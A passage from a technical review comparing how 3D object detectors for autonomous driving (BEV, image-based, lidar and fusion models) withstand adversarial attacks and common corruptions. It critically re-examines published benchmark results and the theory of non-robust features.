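Comparing a matched pair of detectors, which differ mainly in one design choice and face the same attack, helps show how that choice affects fragility. Rankings of detectors don't show this, because most detectors differ in several ways at once. No published pair is perfectly matched, and the remaining differences, such as image resolution and training, sometimes matter as much as the design choice.

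### The disputed effect of the bird's-eye-view map

Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors with a BEV map are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than those without one. Xie and colleagues conclude that BEV detectors are more robust to attacks on position but no more robust to attacks on class. Their main evidence comes from four detectors with ResNet-101 backbones and similar clean scores (0.386 to 0.417 NDS). BEVDepth and BEVDet build a BEV map, while PGD-Det and FCOS3D work directly in the image. The table gives NDS under each attack.

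| Detector | Pixels, class | Pixels, position | Patch, class | Patch, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | 0.1436 | 0.1691 | 0.1301 | 0.1751 |
| BEVDet | 0.1121 | 0.1406 | 0.1176 | 0.1558 |
| PGD-Det | 0.1696 | 0.1105 | 0.1126 | 0.1621 |
| FCOS3D | 0.1536 | 0.1103 | 0.1225 | 0.1296 |

BEVDepth scores 53% higher than PGD-Det under the pixel attack on position, but PGD-Det scores 18% higher than BEVDepth under the pixel attack on class. The four detectors also differ in ways unrelated to the map. BEVDepth and BEVDet had class-balanced training, which probably helped them, but their input images had only an eighth as many pixels, which probably hurt them.

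Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet and BEVDepth on images with four times as many pixels to test the effect of resolution. Under PGD at 1/255, this raised their NDS from about 7 to about 11, closing a third of the gap to FCOS3D, which scored 19.1. Under patches that stay the same for a whole scene, BEVDepth's NDS rose from 17.7 to 20.5, almost level with FCOS3D at 20.6. They treat resolution as a minor factor, which is reasonable for the pixel attack, but it accounts for nearly all of the difference between BEVDepth and FCOS3D under these patches.

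Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from DETR3D and PETR, which Xie and colleagues count as BEV detectors but Zhu and colleagues' definition excludes. The next table takes the 13 configurations in Xie and colleagues' results that use only the current frame, groups them by each definition, and gives the average NDS of each group.

| Pixel attack | DETR3D and PETR count as | BEV detectors | Other detectors |
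|---|---|---|---|
| Class | BEV | 0.135 | 0.162 |
| Class | other | 0.118 | 0.164 |
| Position | BEV | 0.144 | 0.110 |
| Position | other | 0.139 | 0.138 |

If DETR3D and PETR are not counted as BEV detectors, the BEV group loses its advantage under the position attack and falls further behind under the class attack. Small differences mean little because the averages mix related configurations, but the data from Xie and colleagues fit the conclusion of Zhu and colleagues much better when Zhu and colleagues' definition of a BEV detector is used.

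The choice of definition can't explain BEVDepth's 53% lead over PGD-Det, because each of those detectors falls in the same group under either definition. The attack's objective matters here. Zhu and colleagues never attacked position alone. Their attack on the whole training loss also targets classes, so it is more like the class attack, under which both papers find that BEVDepth and BEVDet do worse than FCOS3D.

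Both papers also find BEVFormer weaker than DETR3D under most attacks. In Xie and colleagues' tests, BEVFormer-Base without earlier frames has a lower NDS than DETR3D under all four attacks. But its mAP is slightly higher under the patch attack on class (0.071 against 0.066), so the ranking under that attack depends on the metric. Only some of these comparisons agree with *SABER*, in which Li and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that BEV representations generally improve robustness to changes in the image.

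### Where the damage arises in BEVFormer

Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a BEV map would make a detector fragile. It has five steps:

1. DETR3D and BEVFormer have the same type of backbone, ResNet-101, and both detect objects with a transformer, but only BEVFormer builds a map.
2. PGD at 1/255 changes the backbone's features by nearly the same amount in both. Over 200 samples, the normalised mean square error between clean and attacked features is 4.75 for DETR3D and 4.80 for BEVFormer.
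3. The difference in robustness must therefore arise after the backbone, when BEVFormer builds its map.
4. Under attack, BEVFormer's map shows strong activity in places where there are no objects, and the detector reports objects there.
5. A map covers all the space around the car, most of it empty, so it gives the attacker many redundant features to corrupt.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because two changes of equal size can do very different amounts of harm, as in the linear example at the start. Each attack here targeted a complete detector, so it pushed the features in whatever direction hurt that detector most. One backbone may have allowed a more harmful direction than the other. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *RESBev* that small changes to the features of another BEV model could cause large drops in performance, which is further reason to doubt that the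 size of a change measures its harm.

At the budget where Zhu and colleagues measured the features, the two detectors also differ by only 0.2 points in mAP, compared with 4.2 in NDS. False detections lower precision, and therefore mAP, so if they were the main reason for BEVFormer's weakness, the mAP gap would probably be larger. At 0.1/255 the detectors do differ clearly in mAP (19.5 and 15.7), but the paper gives no feature measurements for that budget.

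BEVFormer and DETR3D aren't fully matched either, because only BEVFormer uses earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues built a version of BEVFormer without earlier frames, but they report its results only under patches. With one patch for each class, it has an NDS of 32.9, compared with 29.5 for DETR3D. With one patch for each object throughout a scene, the scores are 30.3 and 28.3. So the detector with the map did better in the tests that come closest to isolating the map's effect.

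The fourth step has some independent support. Lyu and colleagues hid a car from BEVFormer far more effectively by attacking its map than by attacking its detection scores, and Li and colleagues also attack the map directly. These attacks show that the map is a good target, but they don't show that a detector without one would be safer. Comparing one pair of detectors can't settle that, so a better test would be to train the same detector with and without a map, attack both, and count the false detections in each.

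### Better depth estimates

Xie and colleagues report more closely matched comparisons for other design choices. Each row of the table gives one configuration's scores before and after the change.

| Change | Detector | Clean NDS | Adversarial NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth learned from lidar | BEVDet to BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | 0.3770 → 0.4057 | 0.1069 → 0.1493 |
| Depth learned from lidar | BEVDet to BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | 0.3864 → 0.4167 | 0.1267 → 0.1533 |
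| Earlier frame, left clean | BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 0.3770 → 0.4570 | 0.1069 → 0.1586 |
| Earlier frame, left clean | BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | 0.4057 → 0.4844 | 0.1493 → 0.2144 |
| Earlier frames, attacked | BEVFormer-Small | 0.2623 → 0.4786 | 0.1315 → 0.1593 |
| Earlier frames, attacked | BEVFormer-Base | 0.4128 → 0.5176 | 0.1585 → 0.1445 |
| Larger model | BEVDet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | 0.3770 → 0.3864 | 0.1069 → 0.1267 |
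| Larger model | BEVDepth, ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | 0.4057 → 0.4167 | 0.1493 → 0.1533 |
| Larger model | PETR, ResNet-50 to VoVNet | 0.3667 → 0.4550 | 0.1193 → 0.1529 |
| Larger model | BEVFormer, Small to Base, current frame only | 0.2623 → 0.4128 | 0.1315 → 0.1585 |
| Larger model | BEVFormer, Small to Base, with earlier frames | 0.4786 → 0.5176 | 0.1593 → 0.1445 |
| Class-balanced training | DETR3D | 0.4223 → 0.4342 | 0.1758 → 0.1953 |

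All twelve changes to these detectors raise the clean score, and ten also raise the adversarial score. The other two both result in the same configuration, BEVFormer-Base with earlier frames.

BEVDepth differs from BEVDet only in learning depth from lidar. With a ResNet-50 backbone, this raises the adversarial NDS by 40% and the clean NDS by 8%, so the detector keeps a larger share of its clean score under attack. With ResNet-101, the adversarial gain is 21%.

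Lidar supervision may make BEVDepth more robust in some way other than by improving depth, for example by giving the backbone better features. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate depth. If that is right, the gain should be largest when the attack targets position, but with ResNet-50 it is 66% under the pixel attack on class and 31% under the pixel attack on position. The paper shows that BEVDepth's depth maps look better on ordinary images, but doesn't measure how accurate they remain under attack.

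In tests by Zhu and colleagues, BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet falls from 3.6 points of NDS under PGD at 0.1/255 to 0.2 points under the stronger attack at 1/255. Its lead is larger under patches that stay the same for a whole scene, where it scores 17.7 against BEVDet's 12.7.

A second comparison is between FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which estimates depth better. Measured by mAP, PGD-Det is more robust under all attacks. Measured by NDS, it is level with FCOS3D under the pixel attack on position and behind it under the patch attack on class, although Xie and colleagues describe its improvement in robustness as consistent across all attacks.

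Xie and colleagues also suggest that detectors without a depth module could be more robust. DETR3D supports this, as it has no depth module and has the highest adversarial score of any design that uses only the current frame. But PETR has no depth module either, and with a ResNet-50 backbone it scores 0.1193, well below the 0.1493 of BEVDepth, which has one, so leaving out the depth module is not enough by itself. DETR3D also had the advantage of much larger images than BEVDepth.

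### Clean and attacked history

Adding one clean earlier frame raises the adversarial NDS of BEVDet by 48% and that of BEVDepth by 44%. These gains are large partly because the attacker altered only the current frame, so half of the detector's images were clean. BEVDet's gain comes mostly from smaller errors on the objects it matches, rather than from finding more objects. Its adversarial mAP rises only from 0.063 to 0.077, which accounts for 13% of the gain in NDS. The smaller errors are probably mainly in velocity, because an earlier frame shows how far an object has moved.

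Xie and colleagues attacked every frame, so BEVFormer had no clean earlier frames to rely on. The Base version has a slightly lower NDS with earlier frames than without them, but its mAP is slightly higher (0.085 versus 0.083). The Small version does better with earlier frames under the same attack, though perhaps only because it works so badly without them.

Xie and colleagues attacked every frame and measured how far BEVFormer's map moved from its clean state. The error was 0.11 at the first frame, rose to 0.27 at the third, and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. Corrupted history therefore increased the error over the first few frames, but the error didn't keep growing. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, the error there was 0.16, compared with 0.22 when they attacked all the earlier frames too.

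Using earlier frames helps a detector even when an adversarial patch stays on an object in every frame. Zhu and colleagues gave each object one patch for a whole scene and compared detectors with and without earlier frames. Adding earlier frames raised NDS from 12.7 for BEVDet to 17.5 for BEVDet4D, and from 30.3 to 35.0 for BEVFormer. With one patch for each class, NDS rose from 15.4 to 21.3 for the BEVDet pair and from 32.9 to 35.9 for BEVFormer.

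A patch has a fixed pattern, so it can't be adjusted to the features the detector has stored from earlier frames, as a pixel attack can. The cameras see the patch at changing distances and angles, so it may work in one frame and fail in the next, leaving useful features in the detector's memory. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stored features also make it harder to optimise one pattern over many frames. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Some of the gain may also reflect better clean performance, since earlier frames raise BEVDet's clean NDS by about eight points in the other study.

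### Larger backbones and class-balanced training

Xie and colleagues state that a larger backbone consistently improves robustness. Their table supports this in four of the five comparisons, but the gains vary widely. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raises BEVDet's adversarial NDS by 19% and BEVDepth's by 3%. PETR gains 28% with VoVNet, but that version also receives larger images and, according to one of the paper's tables, had class-balanced training.

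The exception is BEVFormer with earlier frames, whose adversarial NDS falls from 0.1593 for Small to 0.1445 for Base. Most of the fall comes from the pixel attack on class, which lowers the score from 0.1727 for Small to 0.1328 for Base. Base does better than Small under both attacks on position. A plain average of the four kinds of attack is 0.163 for Small and 0.156 for Base, a smaller difference that could easily change with another random seed. The result rules out "consistently", but it is weak evidence that size makes BEVFormer more fragile.

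A backbone that improves clean performance doesn't necessarily improve robustness. Replacing BEVDet's ResNet-50 with Swin-Tiny, a transformer of similar size, raises its clean NDS from 0.377 to 0.404 but leaves its adversarial NDS at 0.107.

The comparison for class-balanced training is the best matched, because both versions of DETR3D have the same design, number of weights and image size. Class balancing raises adversarial NDS by 11% and clean NDS by 3%. Adversarial mAP rises by only 4%, which accounts for about an eighth of the gain in adversarial NDS. One possible reason for the rest is the 10% recall rule in nuScenes. If the retrained detector finds just enough motorcycles or buses to pass that threshold, its measured errors on those classes begin to count, which raises NDS even though average precision hardly changes.

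### Adding lidar

The two camera-lidar detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested withstand image attacks better than camera-only detectors, but they can still fail when the lidar signal is intact. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on the images alone reduce TransFusion's mAP from 67.2 to 28.3 and BEVFusion's from 68.5 to 7.5.

TransFusion first proposes objects from lidar alone and then brings in the images. BEVFusion merges image and lidar features into one map before it proposes anything, so corrupted image features can affect every proposal. BEVFusion is less robust than TransFusion when the attacker alters the images, but more robust when the attacker alters only the lidar points. When Zhu and colleagues attacked both sensors together, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable.

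Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar detectors and one camera-only detector with patches in the images. They first looked for the parts of an image where a patch would do the most damage. For this they optimised a perturbation p together with a mask M, which controls how strongly the perturbation covers each area. The attacked image is

x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M

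where x is the original image. The optimisation lowers the detector's confidence in its objects and also penalises large values in the mask, so the mask stays high only where the perturbation does real damage. If its average value on objects is more than three times its average on the background, the detector counts as object-sensitive. Otherwise it counts as globally sensitive, and a patch on the road or a wall may hide objects nearby.

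Patches on objects worked against all seven detectors and lowered the average confidence in the target from 0.728 to 0.156. Background patches worked against the two globally sensitive detectors, whose mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353. In one example, a patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU (not the BEVFusion discussed above) miss the objects around it, while DeepInteraction still detected every object. A clean mAP of 0.824 is well above what fusion detectors usually score on nuScenes, so the tests probably used easier scenes or objects, and the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues.

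### Older and newer lidar detectors

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* tests four white-box attacks on four detectors that use only lidar. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt divide space into vertical columns, while CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D divide it into small cubes. The attacks add, shift or remove points, or disrupt the detector's internal features. The table gives the percentage of average precision that each detector loses on nuScenes, first for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

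| Detector | Clean mAP | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed | Features disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | 66.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | 70.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 |

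Recent detectors are less vulnerable than their predecessors on cars, although the paper concludes that they are just as vulnerable. Averaged over the four attacks, PillarNeSt loses 21% on cars and the older PointPillars loses 32%, while FocalFormer3D loses 21% and the older CenterPoint loses 25%. The paper's conclusion holds for pedestrians and riders, where FocalFormer3D and CenterPoint both lose about 45%, and PillarNeSt loses 39% compared with 26% for PointPillars.

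These losses are all relative, so they correspond to the retained share. PillarNeSt starts with nearly twice the clean mAP of PointPillars and probably still detects more under most attacks. For some attacks, how a detector divides space matters more than its age. Added points, unlike shifted ones, do the most damage to detectors that divide space into columns. A fifth attack, which used no internal knowledge of the detectors, lowered their scores by at most 2.6%.

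### Predicting the map from earlier frames

Zhuo and colleagues designed *RESBev* to use history without passing corrupted features from frame to frame. It is an add-on for existing BEV detectors. From the previous map and the car's own motion, it predicts what the current map should look like. It then searches the map built from the current images for information that fits the prediction, and adds it:

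final map = predicted map + α · (matching information from the current map)

The network learns the gate α, a number between 0 and 1, so it can rely more on the prediction when the current images look unreliable. In a preliminary test by Zhuo and colleagues with noisy images, a segmentation model's overlap score was 15.5 with one frame, 20.2 and 22.3 with two common ways of merging frames, and 30.1 with a predicted map.

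The add-on in *RESBev* appears to remove almost all the damage from attacks. It raises BEVFormer-Base's NDS from 28.2 to 50.2 under PGD, averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and its clean NDS from 51.8 to 53.3. The training images included FGSM and PGD attacks but not the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the add-on still raises NDS under that attack from 22.8 to 49.9. It increases the number of weights from 69 million to 84 million and slows the detector from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second.

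The detailed results give reason to doubt these gains. Without *RESBev*, PGD, a repeated attack, harms the segmentation model Lift-Splat-Shoot more than the one-step FGSM does, as expected. With *RESBev*, PGD does less harm than FGSM, leaving an overlap score of 31.5 compared with 28.4. For another model, SimpleBEV, the score rises from 30.8 to 32.4 as the PGD budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255 and the attack takes more steps. Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign of gradient masking when a one-step attack does more harm than a repeated one, or when a larger budget does no more damage.

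Attacks computed on the original models and then applied to the versions with *RESBev* could produce the same pattern. The paper describes no attack that follows gradients through the predictor or tries to corrupt its memory. Lift-Splat-Shoot with *RESBev* kept nearly the same score over 50 attacked frames in a row, but that longer test has the same limitation. The reported scores are therefore upper bounds, and an attack designed for *RESBev* could lower them substantially.

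Relying on prediction also creates a risk. Zhuo and colleagues note that the predictor can't foresee a car that suddenly enters the scene, so the detector has to find it in the current images, which the attacker controls. An average score over all vehicles could stay high even if the detector missed most of the cars that had just appeared.

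## Clean accuracy and resistance to blur, noise and bad weather

Fog, motion blur and sensor noise damage an image in the same way whichever detector will process it. A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of such changes to the test images and averages the results. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, define the average as

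corrupted score = (1/|C|) · Σ_c (1/5) · Σ_s score(c, s)

where C is the list of corruptions, c is one of them, and s is one of five severities. An adversarial score instead comes from a search for the change that harms one particular model most, though a pixel attack has to stay within a budget that heavy fog or blur far exceeds.

### Twenty-seven kinds of damage

Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, including snow, sensor noise, fast-moving objects and misaligned sensors. They applied these to three driving datasets, then tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C, 10 on nuScenes-C and 3 on Waymo-C, as the corrupted versions are called. They conclude that robustness to corruption is highly correlated with clean accuracy. The table gives their nuScenes-C results.

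| Detector | Sensors | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Det | cameras | 23.2 | 10.7 | 46% |
| FCOS3D | cameras | 23.9 | 10.3 | 43% |
| DETR3D | cameras | 34.7 | 18.6 | 54% |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 22.8 | 55% |
| PointPillars | lidar | 27.7 | 23.4 | 85% |
| SSN | lidar | 46.7 | 40.4 | 87% |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 49.8 | 84% |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 57.0 | 89% |
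| TransFusion | both | 66.4 | 58.7 | 88% |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 61.0 | 89% |

The rank correlation between clean and corrupted mAP is +0.95 across all ten detectors. But Dong and colleagues warn that the averages aren't directly comparable between kinds of detector, because a detector that uses only lidar isn't affected by camera noise. Within each kind, the order is the same on both scores except for PGD-Det and FCOS3D, which are less than a point apart on each. On KITTI-C, the correlation is +0.89 among the six lidar detectors, although their clean scores span only six points.

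The average can hide large reversals between models under a single corruption. TransFusion has a slightly higher clean mAP than FUTR3D. But when the researchers added errors to the step that corrects lidar points for the car's own movement, TransFusion's mAP fell to 9.0, while FUTR3D's fell only to 31.9.

### Absolute and relative scores in RoboBEV

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 configurations of camera-based detectors on nuScenes images with eight corruptions at three severities. Some corruptions remove whole images, as when a camera fails or drops frames. The benchmark's mean corruption error divides a detector's total shortfall from a perfect NDS of 1 by DETR3D's. This measure, which the paper calls relative robustness, compares a detector with DETR3D and not with its own clean score, so a detector with a high clean score starts with an advantage. The mean resilience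 rate is the average share of its clean NDS that a detector keeps under corruption.

Multiplying a detector's resilience rate by its clean NDS gives its average NDS on corrupted images. Across the 26 configurations, the rank correlation between clean and corrupted NDS is +0.79. It falls to +0.71 without three configurations that run without earlier frames and have clean scores below 0.3. The correlation between clean NDS and resilience rate is only +0.16, or +0.08 without the same three. Xie, Kong and colleagues also conclude from their plots that corrupted NDS rises with clean NDS, but that resilience rate shows no clear trend.

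Sparse4D, which uses earlier frames, has the highest clean NDS of the detectors tested, 0.544, compared with 0.422 for DETR3D. But Sparse4D keeps only 55% of its score on corrupted images, while DETR3D keeps 71%, so both end up at 0.299.

The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 models and reports the same pattern. It also shows that a degraded sensor can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. When the researchers darkened the camera images and left the lidar intact, BEVFusion's NDS fell from 0.714 to 0.679, below the 0.693 of a lidar-only version. A 2025 survey, *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, still lists sensor degradation among the open challenges.

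### Two detectors that change places

Zhu and colleagues tested the same detectors against corruptions and attacks, so the two can be compared directly. This comparison uses motion blur at severity 3 out of 5 and a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Motion blur | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 24.2 (65% kept) | 1.6 (4% kept) |
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 7.4 (25% kept) | 9.3 (31% kept) |

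BEVFormer's mAP is more than three times FCOS3D's under blur, but FCOS3D's is nearly six times BEVFormer's under PGD. BEVFormer does better than FCOS3D under all 12 corruptions in the study, including blur. For the five camera-only detectors, the correlation between clean mAP and average corrupted mAP is +0.90.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the better results of BEV detectors to the richer spatial information in the BEV map. Training and image size probably contribute too. BEVFormer and DETR3D were trained with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour, but FCOS3D was not. BEVFormer kept 95% of its mAP on brightened test images, DETR3D kept 97% and FCOS3D kept 51%. BEVDet kept 97% of its mAP on coarsely pixelated images, probably because it shrinks images to an eighth of their pixels anyway.

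The models rank in nearly the same order on real night scenes as they do on clean scores, again with a correlation of +0.90. BEVFormer scores 37.2 by day and 20.1 at night, and FCOS3D scores 30.1 and 13.9. Darkness may not explain the whole drop, because TransFusion also falls from 67.3 to 39.8 even though its lidar works without daylight. The night scenes may also contain harder or rarer objects.

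Real rain did not measurably hurt BEVFormer, which scores 38.3 on rainy scenes and 36.6 on sunny ones, but Dong and colleagues' simulated rain cut its mAP from 41.7 to 25.0. They report that their simulated weather agrees with real data, but the rain in nuScenes may be milder, and detectors were trained on it. Scores on corrupted data therefore depend heavily on how severe the benchmark's designers made the corruption.

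Zhu and colleagues also blanked three of the six cameras and scored only objects in the areas where two cameras overlap. With all cameras working, BEVFormer had an NDS of 45.0 on these objects and DETR3D 39.1. The scores fell to 37.0 and 32.0 with one set of cameras missing, and to 35.5 and 30.6 with the other. Both detectors therefore kept about 82% of their score in the first case and just under 80% in the second. BEVFormer's lead with missing cameras, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the BEV map, is roughly the one it already had with all cameras working.

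### New test sets for image classifiers

The link between clean accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar images is even closer for classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Every model did worse on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by following the original procedure, than on the original test set. But among models trained in the standard way, accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). For ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, r² was 0.95.

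Because the relation is so regular, they could ask whether a model does better than its clean accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on old images)

Here β is the curve fitted to ordinary models. This measure corrects for clean accuracy more carefully than the retained share does, because it compares a model with others of the same clean accuracy.

Very few models were above the curve on ImageNetV2. The main exceptions were trained on far more data and were only one or two points above it, though one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Adversarially trained models did have an advantage on sets of nearly identical video frames, where a model counts as right only if it classifies every frame correctly. On one such test, they scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction, but their clean accuracy was so much lower that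 ordinary models still scored higher.

Doing better than expected on one kind of test was a poor predictor of doing so on another. Among models that used extra data or a robustness technique, the Pearson correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on artificial corruptions was 0.24, and between ImageNetV2 and PGD attacks it was −0.05.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines in satellite images, wildlife photographs and simulated fog. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. R² was 0.990 across 790 models for CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog.

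The relation doesn't always hold. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions, notably Gaussian noise, and for one way of dividing the wildlife data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to detect cancer, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this relation, together with the agreement between models, to predict their accuracy on shifted data. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data.

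### Why resistance to one kind of damage need not bring the other

The linear model from the start of the report, with its 150,528 inputs, shows how one model can be more robust than another to a change in brightness but less robust to an attack. Brightening every input by b moves the score by b·Σwᵢ, which can be small because positive and negative weights can cancel. An attack with budget ε moves the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which adds up the sizes of the weights regardless of their signs.

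Suppose half of model A's weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, all of model B's weights are +0.005, and both models classify a picture correctly with a score margin of 4 points.

| Change to the picture | Shift in A's score | Shift in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value brightened by 10 levels out of 255 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Attack with a budget of 1 level | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Brightening doesn't affect Model A, but the attack defeats it. Model B withstands the attack, but brightening or darkening the picture will push its score over the boundary. Training on brightened pictures would balance B's weights, but it could leave Σ|wᵢ| unchanged, and so the attack would be just as effective. Training against one known change requires the model to be insensitive to only one direction, while an attacker can choose any direction.

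Random noise falls between the two. It has no fixed direction, so the model can't cancel it by balancing its weights, and its effect shrinks only if the weights shrink too. This fits earlier evidence, cited by Taori and colleagues, that robustness to Gaussian noise is related to robustness to adversarial perturbations.

Some design changes also affect the two scores of real detectors differently, even though these detectors are not linear. The table combines RoboBEV's clean and corrupted scores with the adversarial NDS from Xie and colleagues' earlier attacks on the same configurations.

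| Change | Clean NDS | Corrupted NDS | Adversarial NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frames, BEVFormer-Base | 0.413 → 0.517 | 0.286 → 0.313 | 0.159 → 0.145 |
| ResNet-50 to Swin-Tiny, BEVDet | 0.377 → 0.404 | 0.195 → 0.187 | 0.107 → 0.107 |
| Depth learned from lidar, BEVDet to BEVDepth | 0.377 → 0.406 | 0.195 → 0.231 | 0.107 → 0.149 |
| Class-balanced training, DETR3D | 0.422 → 0.434 | 0.299 → 0.304 | 0.176 → 0.195 |

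Using earlier frames improves BEVFormer-Base's results on corrupted images but not under attack, even though both tests also damaged the earlier frames. Swin-Tiny makes BEVDet worse on corrupted images, mainly because it is less robust to changes in lighting. In the dark, BEVDet keeps 12% of its NDS with Swin-Tiny and 29% with ResNet-50. The other two changes improve all three scores.

### Using a corruption benchmark to judge robustness to attack

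A model's score on corrupted images doesn't set an upper or lower bound on its score under adversarial attack. A model that handles a fixed list of corruptions may still fail under a change that isn't on the list, and one that fails under heavy blur may still handle a change of one intensity level per pixel. Whether the two scores rank models in the same order depends on the attack.

Across the five camera-only detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested, the correlation between average mAP on corrupted images and mAP under PGD at 1/255 is −0.90. The detector with the highest corrupted mAP, BEVFormer, is the worst of the five under this attack. With NDS instead of mAP, the correlation is −0.10. For attacks that use one patch for a whole class of objects, the correlation by mAP is +0.70. Such a patch is closer to a corruption than PGD is, because it can't be adapted to each image.

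Twelve configurations appear in both RoboBEV and Xie and colleagues' adversarial study. Their corrupted and adversarial NDS have a rank correlation of +0.79, slightly higher than the +0.67 between clean and adversarial NDS. This is evidence that the two kinds of robustness can occur together, but the twelve come from only five designs, and the adversarial scores average over many weak attacks. A corruption benchmark might therefore help researchers decide which detectors to attack first. It would be a mistake to use one to pick the detector most robust to attack, though, because BEVFormer-Base with earlier frames ranks first of the twelve on corrupted images but seventh under attack.

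## The explanation from useful but fragile features

BEVFormer copes well with blur, noise and bad weather but fails under changes too small for a person to see. An influential explanation for failures of this kind, developed on image classifiers, is that networks owe part of their accuracy to patterns that are informative but easy to reverse. The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can see it.
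2. Some patterns in real pictures predict the label on clean data, but a small perturbation can make them point to a wrong class.
3. Ordinary training never shows the network an attacked picture, so nothing steers it towards sturdier patterns.

If these claims are true, relying on fragile patterns can make a network both more accurate and easier to attack. Researchers disagree mainly about how common such patterns are in real pictures and how much of networks' fragility they account for.

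Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call the fragile patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on clean pictures, but its worst-case average is negative. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget, and a feature that is robust to changes of 1/255 may not be robust to changes of 8/255.

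### One sturdy feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a small mathematical model in which the argument holds exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number, the sturdy feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is random, with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

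Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

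An attacker who can move every number by up to ε shifts all the weak features towards the wrong class, which moves their average by the full ε. These shifts add up as in the linear example at the start. The sturdy feature is always +1 or −1, so no shift smaller than 1 changes its sign.

| Budget ε | Accuracy from the weak features | Accuracy from the sturdy feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
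| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.06 (2η), the weak features look exactly as they would if the example belonged to the other class. But at 0.01, the classifier with the higher clean accuracy is still the more robust of the two. So which classifier is more robust depends on the budget, even in a model built to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

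### How accuracy limits robustness in this model

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict affects every possible classifier for these data, including one that combines all the features. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for an error rate and not a perturbation, then

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) · δ

against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the sturdy feature reaches on its own.

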